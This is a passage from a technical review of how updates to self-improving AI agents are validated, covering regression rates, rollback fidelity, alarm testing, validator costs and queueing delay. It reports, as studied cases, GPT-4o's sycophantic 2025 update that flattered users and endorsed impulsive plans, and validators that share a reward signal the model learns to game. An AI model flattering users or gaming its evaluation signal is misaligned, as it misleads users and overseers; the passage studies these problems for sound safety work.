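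| Guarantee for the series | proved | not proved for the whole system | proved, including a minimum total gain |

The assumption about tasks matters because a guarantee can fail when conditions change. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that earlier protections against bio-creep control errors only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. Feng and colleagues simulated proposals that were worse on average but better at certain times. Their error-controlled policy accepted some of these, and its average sensitivity over the whole period was 68.7%, compared with 71.2% with no updates.

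Sengupta tries to account for changes that alter the tasks an agent meets. His validator computes a lower bound on the improvement, then subtracts an amount proportional to the difference between the old and new versions' scores. This works only if the owner knows how strongly changes affect the tasks, and Sengupta leaves open whether the combined method is safe. He also left this validator out of the live experiments because it took too long, so the results of those experiments are not evidence for it.

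His rule accepts a change if the corrected bound is above a small negative tolerance. Unless the tolerance is zero, this is a non-inferiority test against the incumbent. That policy led to bio-creep in Feng and colleagues' simulation.

Cai and colleagues' framework requires a change to improve performance on tasks the incumbent fails, while keeping its average effect on tasks the incumbent handles successfully within a limit. Suppose the incumbent fails 40% of tasks, the gain on those tasks adds at least 10 points to overall performance, and average performance on the other 60% changes by at most 5 points. In the worst case, performance on that 60% falls by the full 5 points, so the overall gain is at least 10 − 0.6 × 5 = 7 points. The validator also subtracts a margin for measurement error. If the error probabilities of all the steps add up to no more than the budget, the guaranteed gains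 also add up over the series.

This caution makes it hard for good changes to pass. Cai and colleagues tested 288 proposed changes to a system that writes data-analysis code, using 48 validation tasks for each comparison. The validator accepted two. On separate tasks, with three runs of each version, between 26% and 39% of the proposals appeared to meet the same target, depending on how the system had generated them. The uncertainty in these figures was large. For one rejected change, further runs confirmed a gain of at least 5.5 points on the separate tasks. The validator had estimated the change's contribution on failed tasks at 14.6 points, but the lower bound was 3.8, below the required 5.

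## How is regression after release measured?

The guarantees in the previous section protect an average score, but a release that raises the average can still break cases that the old version handled correctly. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, give an example from two versions of the language model Qwen. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, the old version correctly chose the blue whale, but the new version chose the howler monkey, even though it was more accurate overall. Researchers also call such a regression a negative flip.

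### The regression rate

To count regressions, an evaluator runs both versions on the same cases. Here is an invented example:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| Old version wrong | 70 | 130 | 200 |
| Total | 810 | 190 | 1,000 |

The regression rate is the share of previously correct cases that the new version gets wrong, here 60/800 = 7.5%. The change in the average depends only on the difference between the cases fixed and the cases broken:

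change in average = (70 − 60) / 1,000 = 1 point

A version that fixed 10 cases and broke none would show the same gain with a regression rate of zero. If the new version had fixed 60 cases instead of 70, the average would not have changed.

Some papers use a different denominator. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), an early paper on the problem, divides by all cases, which gives 6% here. Sheng and Lu divide by the cases that the old version got right. The choice matters most when the old version is weak. If it had got only 100 of the 1,000 cases right and the new version broke 60 of those, dividing by all cases would still give 6%, but dividing by the cases the old version got right would give 60%.

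### Regressions and ordinary variation

Language models often answer the same question differently on different runs, so even an unchanged system appears to regress. If a system handles each case correctly 90% of the time, a second run will fail on about 10% of the cases that the first run got right. An evaluator can measure this noise floor by running the old version twice.

*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compares model versions by adapting a method that clinical psychologists use to decide whether a patient's score has changed by more than measurement error. Each version answered 2,000 exam questions ten times. Average accuracy rose from 44.9% with Qwen 2.5 to 47.7% with Qwen 3, but accuracy improved on 15.3% of the questions and got worse on 12.7%. Qwen 3 was better at physics, economics and psychology and worse at law.

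Cacioli used a lenient threshold, counting a shift of two answers in ten as a real change. On a question that a model gets right half the time, chance alone produces a shift at least that large about half the time. But the median shift among the changed Qwen questions was nine answers in ten, so chance can't explain most of them.

Cacioli also tried the usual shortcut of one answer per version on two versions of another model, Llama. The shortcut missed 42% of the questions that the ten-run method classified as changed, and 25% of the changes it flagged were noise according to the ten-run method. The 42% may be too high because the threshold was lenient.

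### Four measures on the live system

After release, an evaluator can also measure how often new versions go wrong and how much harm they do before someone rolls them back.

The **share of releases rolled back** is easy to collect but can mislead, because a low share may mean that the team missed bad changes. Validator B accepts 925 changes, of which 475 are bad. If the team later withdraws 40% of the bad changes and mistakenly withdraws 2% of the good ones, it rolls back 199 releases, or 21.5%. If it catches only 4% of the bad changes and withdraws the same 2% of the good ones, it rolls back just 3.0% and leaves 456 bad changes in use.

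**Time to detection.** This runs from the release until someone recognises the fault. The time needed to restore the old version comes on top.

**Cases affected before rollback.** Suppose a system handles 1,000 conversations an hour and the new version breaks 6% of them, as in the table above. If the team notices after 20 hours and needs another four to roll back, the release will have broken 1,440 conversations. A staged release to 10% of users would have broken 144 if detection took the same time, but detection may well take longer with fewer users.

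Wang and Qi define **restoration fidelity** as the share of test tasks that have the same outcome after the rollback as before the change. They also define a release's **blast radius** as the share of tasks whose outcome changed in either direction while the release was live.

### What a rollback restores

The 17% figure in the first section is the average blast radius of Wang and Qi's three prompt changes, minus the noise floor. The noise floor was 8%, the share of the 50 tasks on which two runs of the unchanged airline agent differed. With the changes, outcomes differed on 24%, 28% and 24% of tasks. The 95% interval for the average excess over the noise floor is 8 to 27 percentage points.

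The 18 improvements and 20 regressions nearly cancelled out in the average. But the original agent had solved just over half of its tasks, and the raw regression rate among those was roughly a quarter, about a third of which could be noise. Even a perfect rollback could not undo these regressions, because in a live system customers would already have received the results.

The next table compares restoring a stored copy of the old prompt with the three model-written undos mentioned earlier.

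| Method | Tasks with the same outcome as before | Same figure when nothing had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Stored copy | 95% | 95% |
| First written undo | 75% | 98% |
| Second written undo | 83% | 98% |
| Third written undo | 90% | 98% |

The stored copy's result is unsurprising, since the restored prompt is identical to the original, but it confirms that the measurement works. The written undos are weaker evidence because they were close rewrites of one another and Wang and Qi tested them on a different set of tasks. The validator also refused all three, so their figures show what would have happened if the platform had installed them. The experiment covered only prompts. A loop that retrains a model without keeping the old weights would face the same problem, but nobody has measured it in that setting.

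Undoing an update often takes more than restoring the old prompt. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends testing the entire recovery procedure in advance, including the agent's stored memory, tool versions and any steps needed to convert data back. If the agent has written to outside systems, recovery may need compensating transactions, such as reversing a payment. The paper also advises identifying irreversible actions before the new version goes live and applying stricter controls to them.

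A rollback can also fail because operating conditions have changed, and restoring the old software does not fix problems such as noisy sensors or delayed motors. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested upgrades to robot-like agents that met new problems of this kind after release. Rollback succeeded in 79.6% of attempts, and task performance recovered only partly.

### Regressions that build up during a loop

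*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* shows how often a useful change breaks something else. Its validator tested new rules by replaying recorded sessions and rejected 383 of them. Of these, 172 failed to fix their target. The other 211 fixed their target but lowered a score on a protected case by at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the conflicts mentioned in the first section. One of these rules lowered the task-completion score by 0.60.

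The validator caught these 211 regressions before any of the rules involved became permanent, so the count doesn't directly measure how often released rules cause harm. A rule could still influence the agent during its trial. Each test has at most two protected cases, which makes the count too low, but a single replay of an unpredictable agent can also raise it by making a harmless rule look harmful.

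The study also tracked performance as approved rules accumulated. In one of five configurations, the self-modifying agent began 1.7 points ahead of an unmodified agent on the same tasks and ended 1.6 points behind, while its active rules grew from 13 to 70. The decline was not visible in its average over the whole run, which was still slightly higher than the unmodified agent's, at 66.2 compared with 65.8. The other four configurations showed no significant decline. With five configurations, chance alone would produce a result this strong in at least one about one time in ten.

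A second check, which replayed all the stored cases with the full set of rules, did not catch this decline. It looked for a drop of at least 5 points on a single stored case, but the decline was smaller and spread over many tasks. The stored cases also came only from sessions where something had gone wrong. The researchers suggest that the growing set of rules may have crowded the model's context or given conflicting advice, but they cannot tell these explanations apart from their data.

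*MedForge-RSI* put a detector of faked medical images through 20 rounds of changes to its notes and tools. Accuracy typically rose for 4 to 10 rounds, then fell. Across 18 configurations, the final version scored an average of 3.0 points below the best round, and four configurations finished no better than the unchanged detector. Part of the 3.0-point gap is the winner's curse, but later proposals also became repetitive, with one run proposing the same note in eight consecutive versions.

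In another run, the validator accepted seven changes in one round, each of which had passed its own test. Together they reversed the detector's habits:

| | Real images recognised, of 100 | Fakes recognised, of 100 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged detector | 60 | 99 | 79.5% |
| After the changes | 94 | 72 | 83.0% |

Accuracy rose, but at least 27 of the 99 fakes that the detector used to catch now passed as genuine, a regression rate of at least 27% for fakes. Ten more rounds did not fix this. The researchers added a check that rejects the whole batch if the recognition rate for either kind of image shifts sharply. Measuring the regression rate separately for each important group of cases would also reveal this problem.

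When the loop automatically returned to its best earlier state after any fall of more than 3 points, final accuracy was 4.5 points lower than without this rule, because the rollback also discarded later improvements. That difference may be due to chance, however, since accuracy ranged from 74.5% to 87.0% when the researchers repeated the configuration without rollback on new data.

The same variation weakens the first section's estimate that testing changes was worth 17.5 points. That estimate comes from a run in which a small programming error made the validator approve every proposal for a day. The run finished at 69.5%, compared with 87.0% for the same configuration with a working validator. The two repeats with a working validator finished at only 76.5% and 74.5%, so the true benefit may be nearer 10 points. Nobody noticed the error sooner because the main evaluation used different code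 and kept working normally.

### Testing the alarm

A regression alarm makes the same two kinds of error as a validator, so it needs testing too. Ren and Ahn (2026) tested one for a business-analysis agent in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, using logs of 8,537 conversational turns from 1,136 users.

The first check measured how often the alarm goes off when nothing has changed. It randomly split the users into two halves 4,000 times and compared the halves on seven measures, such as the failure rate and the response time. Any significant difference is a false alarm, because both halves used the same agent. A standard test that treated every turn as independent raised at least one false alarm in 98% of the splits.

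Testing seven measures at once explains only part of this. If the measures were independent and the test's error estimates were right, about 28% of splits would raise an alarm. The main problem is that data from the same user are clustered, like repeated runs of one task, so a few heavy users can shift a rate. When Ren and Ahn calculated the uncertainty by user and adjusted the thresholds on half of the splits, only 4.5% of the other half raised false alarms. But every split reshuffled the same 1,136 people, so this does not show that the thresholds will suit future users.

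Next, they added defects to the logs of one half, for example by blanking out answers, and repeated this 300 times at each strength. The table gives the smallest increase that the adjusted alarm detected at least 80% of the time.

| Measure | Normal level | Smallest increase detected |
|---|---|---|
| Failed turns | 3.6% | 3.2 points |
| Failed long reports | 8.0% | 9.7 points |
| Response time | 40 seconds | 46% |
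| User repeats the request | 13.6% | 18.1 points |
| User repeats the request after a failure | 51.5% | 35.5 points |
| Agent names its operator unprompted | 1.6% | 2.1 points |
| Agent uses a template wrongly | 1.1% | 1.5 points |

This alarm is reliable only when failures nearly double. Detecting an increase half as large would take about four times as many users. Real defects may also be harder to catch than the planted ones, which Ren and Ahn spread randomly over users. They have not yet connected the alarm to live releases.

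A fixed threshold can also miss regressions. In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026), a robot system rolls back a skill if performance drops by more than 15%. By design, smaller regressions go undetected. In one of four runs, the rule never triggered a rollback, although the researchers had planted three regressions.

Relying on the self-improving system to detect its own regressions is riskier still. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) had AI agents write programs for five kinds of task, along with checks to detect when something was wrong. The researchers then changed the programs' environments and counted a failure when a program lost more than half of its performance. For four of the five kinds of task, the checks missed at least half of the failures (52% to 89% for the main model). For three of those four, a simple rule that raised an alarm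 when successes fell below half their normal number missed only 7% to 9% of failures.

When Cao and colleagues called the main model back without telling it what had changed, it repaired at least 90% of the missed failures in the three domains where they tested this. When they told it that only its own checks would call it back, the share of failures it missed fell from 69% to 6% in an arcade game and from 95% to 0% in a set of office-style tasks. Three open models given the same information still missed 84% to 100%. These failures came from changed surroundings rather than a bad release, but an alarm has to detect both.

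### Two live systems

There is little published evidence from live systems. At LinkedIn, Wang and colleagues monitored escalations to human staff, user ratings, response time, satisfaction scores and moderation incidents during their two-week comparison, and none got worse under the self-evolved agent. They also describe a fault in the search index behind the agent. Rebuilding the index took hours, but redirecting questions to a safe set of documents cut the recovery time to minutes. They do not report how many releases they rolled back.

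Their comparison cannot give a regression rate either, because each user saw only one version. The old agent completed 61.9% of cancellation requests without a handoff, and the new one completed 66.6%. The new agent may still complete every request that the old one could, or it may fail on up to 54% of them, if the old agent could have completed all of the 33.4% of requests that the new one failed. To find out, the team would have to replay recorded conversations with both versions, but a recorded customer can't respond to a new answer.

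The best-documented failure occurred in a release that people managed, without a self-improvement loop. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had passed its offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it first had liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for flattery and trusted the positive results.

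The release began on Thursday, 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's instructions to limit the damage. A full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours. OpenAI therefore took about three days to detect the problem and about five to fully restore the earlier version. OpenAI doesn't report how many conversations were harmful, but its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, so even a rare fault would have affected many.

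According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone; the same was true in the medical-image study. One of OpenAI's changes rewarded the model for thumbs-up ratings from users, and the trial before release also relied partly on such ratings. A validator that shares a signal with the training reward will tend to approve whatever the model has learned to do to get that signal.

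A person's overall impression can reveal a fault that separate measures miss. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes a regression in a real-time agent that appeared on a test channel and never reached the live system. The average rating for overall impression fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10, while scores on a technical checklist barely moved. Nearly all the ratings came from one person, so a change in that reviewer's standards could explain part of the fall, although ratings of the live system stayed flat over the same weeks.

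### Why live labels are late and incomplete

Every measure of live regressions requires knowing which cases went wrong. In Ren and Ahn's logs, the clearest sign was a user coming back with the same request, which happened in 38.6% of next sessions after a failure and 6.4% of those after a success. But the typical user returned 9 minutes after a failure and 18 hours after a success, so users who had a bad experience will be overrepresented among those who return in the first hours after a release.

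Other users never return, which leaves no outcome to record. Most sessions had only one question, and 28.5% of those had no later session that could show whether the answer had worked. Ren and Ahn warn that people who fail silently tend to leave first, so counting silence as success makes the agent look better than it is. Users were more likely to come back within seven days after a failure (79.1%) than after a success (60.4%), often to try the same thing again, so a high return rate isn't proof of success either.

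Incomplete labels can even reverse a comparison, as partial auditing did in the simulated credit screen. Suppose the old version fails in 10% of conversations and users report 40% of those failures, so the team sees a failure rate of 4%. The new version fails in 15%, but its wrong answers are more convincing and users report only 20% of them, so the team sees a failure rate of 3%.

Sheng and Lu tested whether a model's own behaviour could replace the missing labels. On multiple-choice questions that the old version had answered correctly, the new version's low confidence was a good sign of a regression, ranking a random regression above a random unharmed case 82% to 85% of the time. On all questions, including those the old version had got wrong, this fell to between 59% and 63%, where 50% is chance. The lower figures are the relevant ones for a live system, because nobody knows in advance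 which questions the old version would have answered correctly.

They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version. Only one of the three examples they discuss showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points on 164 programming problems, or about three problems. They chose the warning signal after seeing the results, so a live system would probably gain less.

Labelling a random sample of conversations avoids the bias from silent users, but it is slow. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in failures from 3% to 4%, a team needs about 5,300 labelled conversations from each version. At 300 labels a week, the rate of the recommendation team described earlier, labelling the new version's conversations alone would take about 18 weeks.

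## How should cost and delay be counted?

A check that needs 18 weeks of labelling is of little use to a loop that releases every week, however cheap each label is, so delay should be counted separately from cost. Cost per verdict is the computing and labour cost of one decision. Time to verdict runs from when a candidate is ready until the decision, including any wait. Verdicts per hour is how many decisions a validator can deliver in an hour, and human review time is how many minutes a person spends on each candidate.

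Running more tests at once produces more verdicts per hour, but it does not always make each verdict arrive sooner. *AgentAssemble* (Fu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that rewrites the instructions of an agent that assembles 3D objects, such as cash registers, from separate parts. To judge a rewrite, the validator has the agent assemble 40 objects three times each. One run takes about two minutes and 14 run at once, so the 120 runs take roughly 17 minutes. Rerunning the current version for comparison doubles that. More machines would shorten this wait, but not LinkedIn's two-week comparison. LinkedIn could run several comparisons side by side to get more verdicts per month, but each would still take two weeks.

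### Cost per good change kept

Cost per verdict alone misleads because it ignores what the verdicts achieve. Rejecting everything, for example, costs nothing per verdict.

A loop pays for every proposal and every check, but it benefits only from the good changes it keeps. If θ is the base rate, each proposal yields θ(1 − FRR) good changes on average, so

cost per good change kept = (cost to propose + cost to check) / [θ(1 − FRR)]

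Suppose a proposal costs $4, a check by validator A or B costs $1, and 5% of proposals are good, as before.

| Validator | Cost per good change kept | Bad changes kept for each good one |
|---|---|---|
| A | $5 / (0.05 × 0.40) = $250 | 0.5 |
| B | $5 / (0.05 × 0.90) = $111 | 1.1 |
| Accept everything, no check | $4 / 0.05 = $80 | 19 |

B could cost up to $7.25 per check before A became cheaper, because $11.25 / 0.045 is also $250. Better proposals help too. If a stronger model doubled the base rate to 10%, the loop could spend up to $9 on each proposal and still pay no more than $111 per good change with B.

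The last row of the table shows that accepting everything looks cheapest, because the formula leaves out harm. The formula can compare validators only once the loop's owner has also assigned a cost to bad changes, which the next section covers.

Human review adds to the cost. If a person spends ten minutes reviewing each accepted change, the review time per good change is ten minutes divided by the validator's precision, or about 15 minutes for A and 21 for B. At $60 an hour, that adds about $15 per good change for A and $21 for B.

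The owner should spread one-time costs over all later verdicts. Gupta and Joshi report that an automatic procedure repaired nine of eleven exploitable coding tasks for $3.60. Such a repair improves every later verdict, whereas a second judge costs money each time it is used.

### A cheap screen before a full check

A loop can save money by running a cheap screen first and the full check only on candidates that pass. If the screen costs c₁ and passes a share p₁ of candidates, and the full check costs c₂, then

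expected checking cost = c₁ + p₁c₂

A candidate has to pass both stages. If their errors are independent once the candidate's true quality is given, the error rates combine as follows:

combined FAR = FAR₁ × FAR₂

combined FRR = 1 − (1 − FRR₁)(1 − FRR₂)

Suppose a ten-cent screen accepts 30% of bad changes and rejects 5% of good ones. It passes 33% of all candidates on to validator B.

| | B alone | Screen, then B |
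|---|---|---|
| Checking cost per candidate | $1.00 | $0.43 |
| FAR | 5% | 1.5% |
| FRR | 10% | 14.5% |
| Precision | 48.6% | 75.0% |
| Cost per good change kept | $111 | $104 |

The saving is small here because proposals account for most of the cost. If the full check cost $20, the screen would cut the cost per good change from $533 to $251.

When the two stages make correlated errors, they let more bad changes through at the same cost. If their errors on bad changes have a correlation of 0.2, the combined FAR is 3.5% instead of 1.5%. In the worst case, the screen accepts every bad change that B accepts, and the combined FAR stays at B's 5%. Correlation also lowers the combined FRR, because the two stages reject more of the same good changes. Two model judges are likely to share mistakes, as the nine-judge panel did, so a different kind of screen, such as a program that checks the format,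 should add more protection.

Before the full check, Fu and colleagues' loop tries each edit on three training objects and drops it if the score doesn't rise after two attempts. In two of eleven rounds no edit passed this trial, so the loop skipped the full check. The full check accepted three of the nine edits that passed. One of the rejected edits had scored 0.09 higher than the current version on the training objects (on a scale from 0 to 1) but 0.013 lower on the separate objects, so the trial could not have replaced the full check.

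Checking was worthwhile in this experiment. With both stages, the score on 40 new objects rose from 0.474 to 0.681. In a run that kept every edit, the score rose by about 0.09 after three rounds but fell back to 0.475 after nine. By then the instructions were almost four times as long as in the checked run, and the agent must read them at the start of every task. A false accept can therefore raise running costs as well as lower quality. Each figure comes from a single run of the loop.

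### Rechecking only the rejections

A second validator can also check the candidates that the first one rejected. A candidate then needs to pass only one of the two, so the combined FRR falls and the combined FAR rises. This makes sense when the first validator rarely accepts bad candidates, as with answer-matching rules.

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) first measured how many correct answers such a rule discards. A language model wrote four answers to each of about 250,000 mathematics problems, and the rule rejected 226,000 answers that were in the required format. Two other models re-examined these rejections, and both judged 87,000 of them (38.5%) to be correct. The researchers checked 200 of these 87,000 by hand and found that 199 were correct. The 38.5% is a share of rejections, not an FRR, because calculating an FRR also requires the number of correct answers that the rule accepted.

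Most of these mistakes involved formatting, notation or ordinary words in an answer. In early training, the rule marked all eight of the model's attempts wrong for 50% of questions, but all eight were actually wrong for only 35%. For the other 15%, the model had found a right answer but could learn nothing from it.

TinyV is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that takes the question, the stored answer and the rejected answer as input and outputs only "True" or "False". The training loop calls it only after the rule has rejected an answer. Xu and colleagues trained two models on 5,000 questions, one with TinyV and one without.

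| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, rule alone | With TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rule alone | With TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HardVerify-Math* | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| *MATH* | 72.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
| *AMC* | 44.6% | 43.4% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| *Olympiad* | 31.7% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 37.0% |
| Average | 51.8% | 54.5% | 57.2% | 60.0% |

The average gains of 2.6 and 2.8 points come mostly from *HardVerify-Math*, a set the researchers assembled from questions with answers that rules tend to misjudge. On the other three tests, the gains averaged only 0.2 and 1.6 points. The training questions were also ones where the rule had rejected correct answers, so the benefit on ordinary questions may be smaller.

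The recheck added about 6% to the time per training step. A version that wrote out an analysis before answering performed about as well but needed 53.7 hours of training instead of 18.7. Gupta and Joshi cite another combination of a rule and a model that gained 2.3 points but took 25.7% more training time. They also cite a model that was far more accurate than a rule at marking answers but improved training by only 0.8 points, so accuracy on a fixed set is a poor guide to how much a validator that needs more compute will improve training.

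As Gupta and Joshi point out, nobody has reported TinyV's own FAR. If TinyV wrongly accepted 5% of the 139,000 rejected answers that were not confirmed as correct, it would add about 7,000 false accepts, far fewer than the 87,000 correct answers it could recover. But if those false accepts shared a feature that a model can learn to produce, training could make such errors far more common.

Rechecking rejections works less well in a release loop when good changes are rare. Validator A rejects 97% of candidates in the running example, so sending only its rejections to B would save little compared with sending B every candidate. If the two validators' errors were independent, the pair would accept 470 good changes but also 565 bad ones.

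### Scoring or reasoning

Some model validators read a candidate and output only a score, while others write out their reasoning before deciding, which takes much longer. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) timed both kinds on competition mathematics problems, using one graphics processor, in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*. Generating 32 answers took 1,434 seconds. A small scoring model then checked all 32 in 1.66 seconds, whereas a reasoning validator that checked each answer twice took 3,424 seconds.

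Checking time matters because the loop could otherwise use it to generate more answers. When Montgomery and colleagues gave scoring and the reasoning validator the same total time for generating and checking, scoring did better for any budget under 22.5 minutes. With more time, extra answers added little and the reasoning validator did better. The largest reported lead for scoring, 15.3 percentage points, is less impressive than it looks because it occurred at 13.8 minutes, when the reasoning validator had time to check only one answer, twice, and so had nothing to choose from. In the same time, the loop could generate and score 16 answers. At 15.7 minutes, enough for the reasoning validator to compare four answers, the lead was 2.8 points.

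The scores were useful only in combination with a vote. These are the results with 32 answers per problem:

| How the loop picks an answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One answer, no selection | 51.9% |
| Highest score | 60.8% |
| Most common answer | 66.6% |
| Highest total score among matching answers | 68.8% |

Picking the highest-scoring answer was worse than counting votes, which requires no validator. Adding up the scores of matching answers gained another 2.2 points for about 0.1% more time. But this works only if answers can match, and proposed changes to an agent usually don't, unlike final answers in mathematics. The two validators also differed in size and training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

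### Asking the same judge again

Another way to spend more on validation is to collect several verdicts from one judge. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this helps on tasks that agents carry out through the command line. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored a successful and a failed attempt at the same task, and the researchers counted how often the successful one scored higher.

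Averaging 16 repeats raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%. Averaging doesn't reduce bias, so each additional repeat helps less. The 2.8-point gain doesn't justify 16 times the cost if a cheaper method does as well.

A finer score improved accuracy without extra calls. A judge normally reports its single most likely score. Kwok and colleagues instead averaged 20 score levels, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. This raised accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5%, and one such score was about as accurate as 16 ordinary ones. Averaging separate scores for three criteria (whether the attempt met the requirements, produced the right output and avoided errors) reached 78.3%, compared with 75.2% to 76.4% for any one criterion. The test used only 200 sampled attempts, so gaps of two or three points are uncertain.

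Finer scores mainly help by breaking ties, which occurred in 26.7% of comparisons with a single ordinary score. But breaking ties is not always an advantage. In 100 comparisons of one pair of attempts, the ordinary judge scored the right one higher 12 times, tied 88 times and never scored the wrong one higher. The finer score favored the right one 77 times and the wrong one 23 times. With the ordinary judge, a loop that keeps the incumbent after a tie would never have replaced the right attempt with the wrong one.

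Comparing every pair also becomes expensive as the number of candidates grows. Twenty candidates form 190 pairs. Kwok and colleagues first compare each candidate with two others, then compare every candidate with the few that did best. If the top three are used, both rounds together take 74 comparisons.

### Extra runs for borderline candidates

Repeat runs are most useful when they might change the decision. Fu and colleagues' validator accepts a rewrite if its average lead over the current version is at least 1.5 standard errors. If the lead is between 0.5 and 1.5, both versions get three more runs on each of the 40 objects, and the validator decides again using all the runs.

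The loop needed extra runs in one of nine full checks. They reduced the rewrite's lead to 0.03 standard errors, and the rewrite stayed rejected. The loop used 240 extra runs, whereas doubling the runs for every rewrite would have taken 2,160. One case can't show how often extra runs prevent a good change from being rejected.

A second chance also raises the FAR, because only rejected candidates get one. If the extra runs were independent of the original ones, a rewrite with no real effect would pass about 10% of the time instead of 7%. A stricter threshold could offset this. An error budget further increases the number of comparisons that later tests need.

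### What a delay costs

If a loop waits for each verdict before proposing the next change, a slow validator reduces the number of rounds. Suppose proposing a change takes 10 minutes and 5% of proposed changes are good. Validator A takes 20 minutes per verdict and accepts 40% of the good changes, so the loop completes 48 rounds a day and keeps an average of 48 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.96 good changes. Validator B accepts 90% of the good changes, so the loop keeps more of them per day with B as long as B takes less than 57.5 minutes per verdict. If B takes longer than that, the system improves faster with A, even though A is less accurate.

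The loop can avoid waiting by proposing new changes while earlier ones are still in the queue, but the incumbent that a change was compared with may be replaced before the verdict arrives. If Validator B, which accepts 9.25% of candidates, decides on ten others while a change waits, there is a 62% chance that the incumbent has been replaced. If it has, the loop must test the change again or risk a conflict like the one between the seven medical-image changes that had each passed alone.

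Osmani (2026) warns that slow tests also lead agents to run fewer tests on larger batches of changes, which makes faults harder to locate. The warning appears in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, which describes practice at Anthropic, where the Claude model writes and reviews about 90% of the code for the company's coding agent. If a batch of eight changes fails because of one fault, finding it by repeatedly halving the batch takes three more tests.

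A fault also continues to do harm while its repair waits for approval. In the earlier example, a fault broke 6% of 1,000 conversations an hour, or about 10,000 a week, so a two-week comparison of the repair would let it break about 20,000. False rejects prolong the wait, indefinitely if the error is systematic. If the errors are random and the loop proposes the repair once a week, the validator rejects it FRR / (1 − FRR) times on average before accepting it. For A, that adds 1.5 weeks and 15,000 broken conversations, compared with about 1,100 broken conversations for B.

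### When proposals arrive faster than verdicts

Suppose a validator can check 10 changes an hour and the loop proposes 12. The backlog grows by two changes every hour. After a day, 48 changes are waiting, and a new one will wait almost five hours.

Queues form even when the validator is fast enough on average, because proposals sometimes arrive close together and some checks take longer than others. In the simplest model, proposals arrive at random at an average rate of λ per hour, and the validator checks them one at a time at an average rate of μ per hour, with checking times that vary randomly. The average time to verdict is then 1 / (μ − λ) hours.

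| Proposals per hour, with ten verdicts per hour | Average time to verdict | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 minutes | 1 |
| 8 | 30 minutes | 4 |
| 9 | 1 hour | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 hours | 19 |
| 10 or more | grows without limit | grows without limit |

Going from 8 to 9.5 proposals an hour quadruples the time to verdict but doesn't change the cost per verdict. A screen can shorten the queue. If the ten-cent screen from the earlier example passes a third of 12 proposals an hour, four reach the full check each hour and the average time there falls to ten minutes.

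Human review is often the slowest stage. Osmani writes that someone who must check everything personally can run only one or two agents at a time, whereas automatic checks allow dozens or hundreds. These are a practitioner's estimates, but a simple calculation also shows a large gain. A person who needs ten minutes per review can handle at most six changes an hour. If that person reviews only the changes that validator B accepts, the limit rises to 65 proposals an hour, or to about 200 with validator A. The reviewer may catch bad changes that the validator accepts, but won't see the good changes it rejects.

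## How can the measures be combined to choose a validator?

A reviewer who checks only accepted changes can handle three times as many proposals under validator A as under validator B. But A discards 300 of the 500 good changes, while B discards 50. Choosing between them requires a rule for weighing one error against the other, and the table compares four such rules.

| Rule | What it assumes | Choice in the running example |
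|---|---|---|
| Cap the FAR, then minimise the FRR | The owner knows how high an FAR is tolerable | A with a cap of 2%, B with a cap of 5% |
| Maximise J | Both error rates matter equally | B |
| Require a minimum agreement (MCC) with the reference check | The same minimum suits every setting | B with a minimum of 0.6, either with 0.4 |
| Maximise expected net value | The owner can put a value on good and bad changes | Depends on the harm a bad change does |

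### Capping one error rate

A cap on the FAR suits loops in which false accepts do serious damage, but it does not cap the damage itself. If the base rate falls from 5% to 1%, validator A goes from accepting 0.5 bad changes for each good one to accepting 2.5. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) criticises medical rules such as "at least 90% sensitivity" on similar grounds. Such a rule can lead to very different decision thresholds, depending on how common the disease is and how many healthy people the test flags.

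Capping the FRR makes more sense in some loops. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) consider AI-written solutions to research problems, where experts review everything the validator accepts. They limit the FRR first, because a false reject may lose a discovery while a false accept wastes an expert's time, and then reject as many bad solutions as possible. A 10% cap on the FRR would rule out validator A, which would lose 60% of the discoveries, even though A would need fewer reviews than B for each good solution found.

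Sometimes no useful validator meets the cap. On a set of competition problems, Nie and colleagues found that a single verdict from one model could not keep the FRR at or below 5%, so the only way to meet the cap was to accept every solution. Counting repeated votes let the same model reject 38% of wrong solutions within the cap. Splitting the work into two steps, one that proposes specific errors and another that checks whether each is real and serious, raised that share to 70%, and training the second step raised it to 90%.

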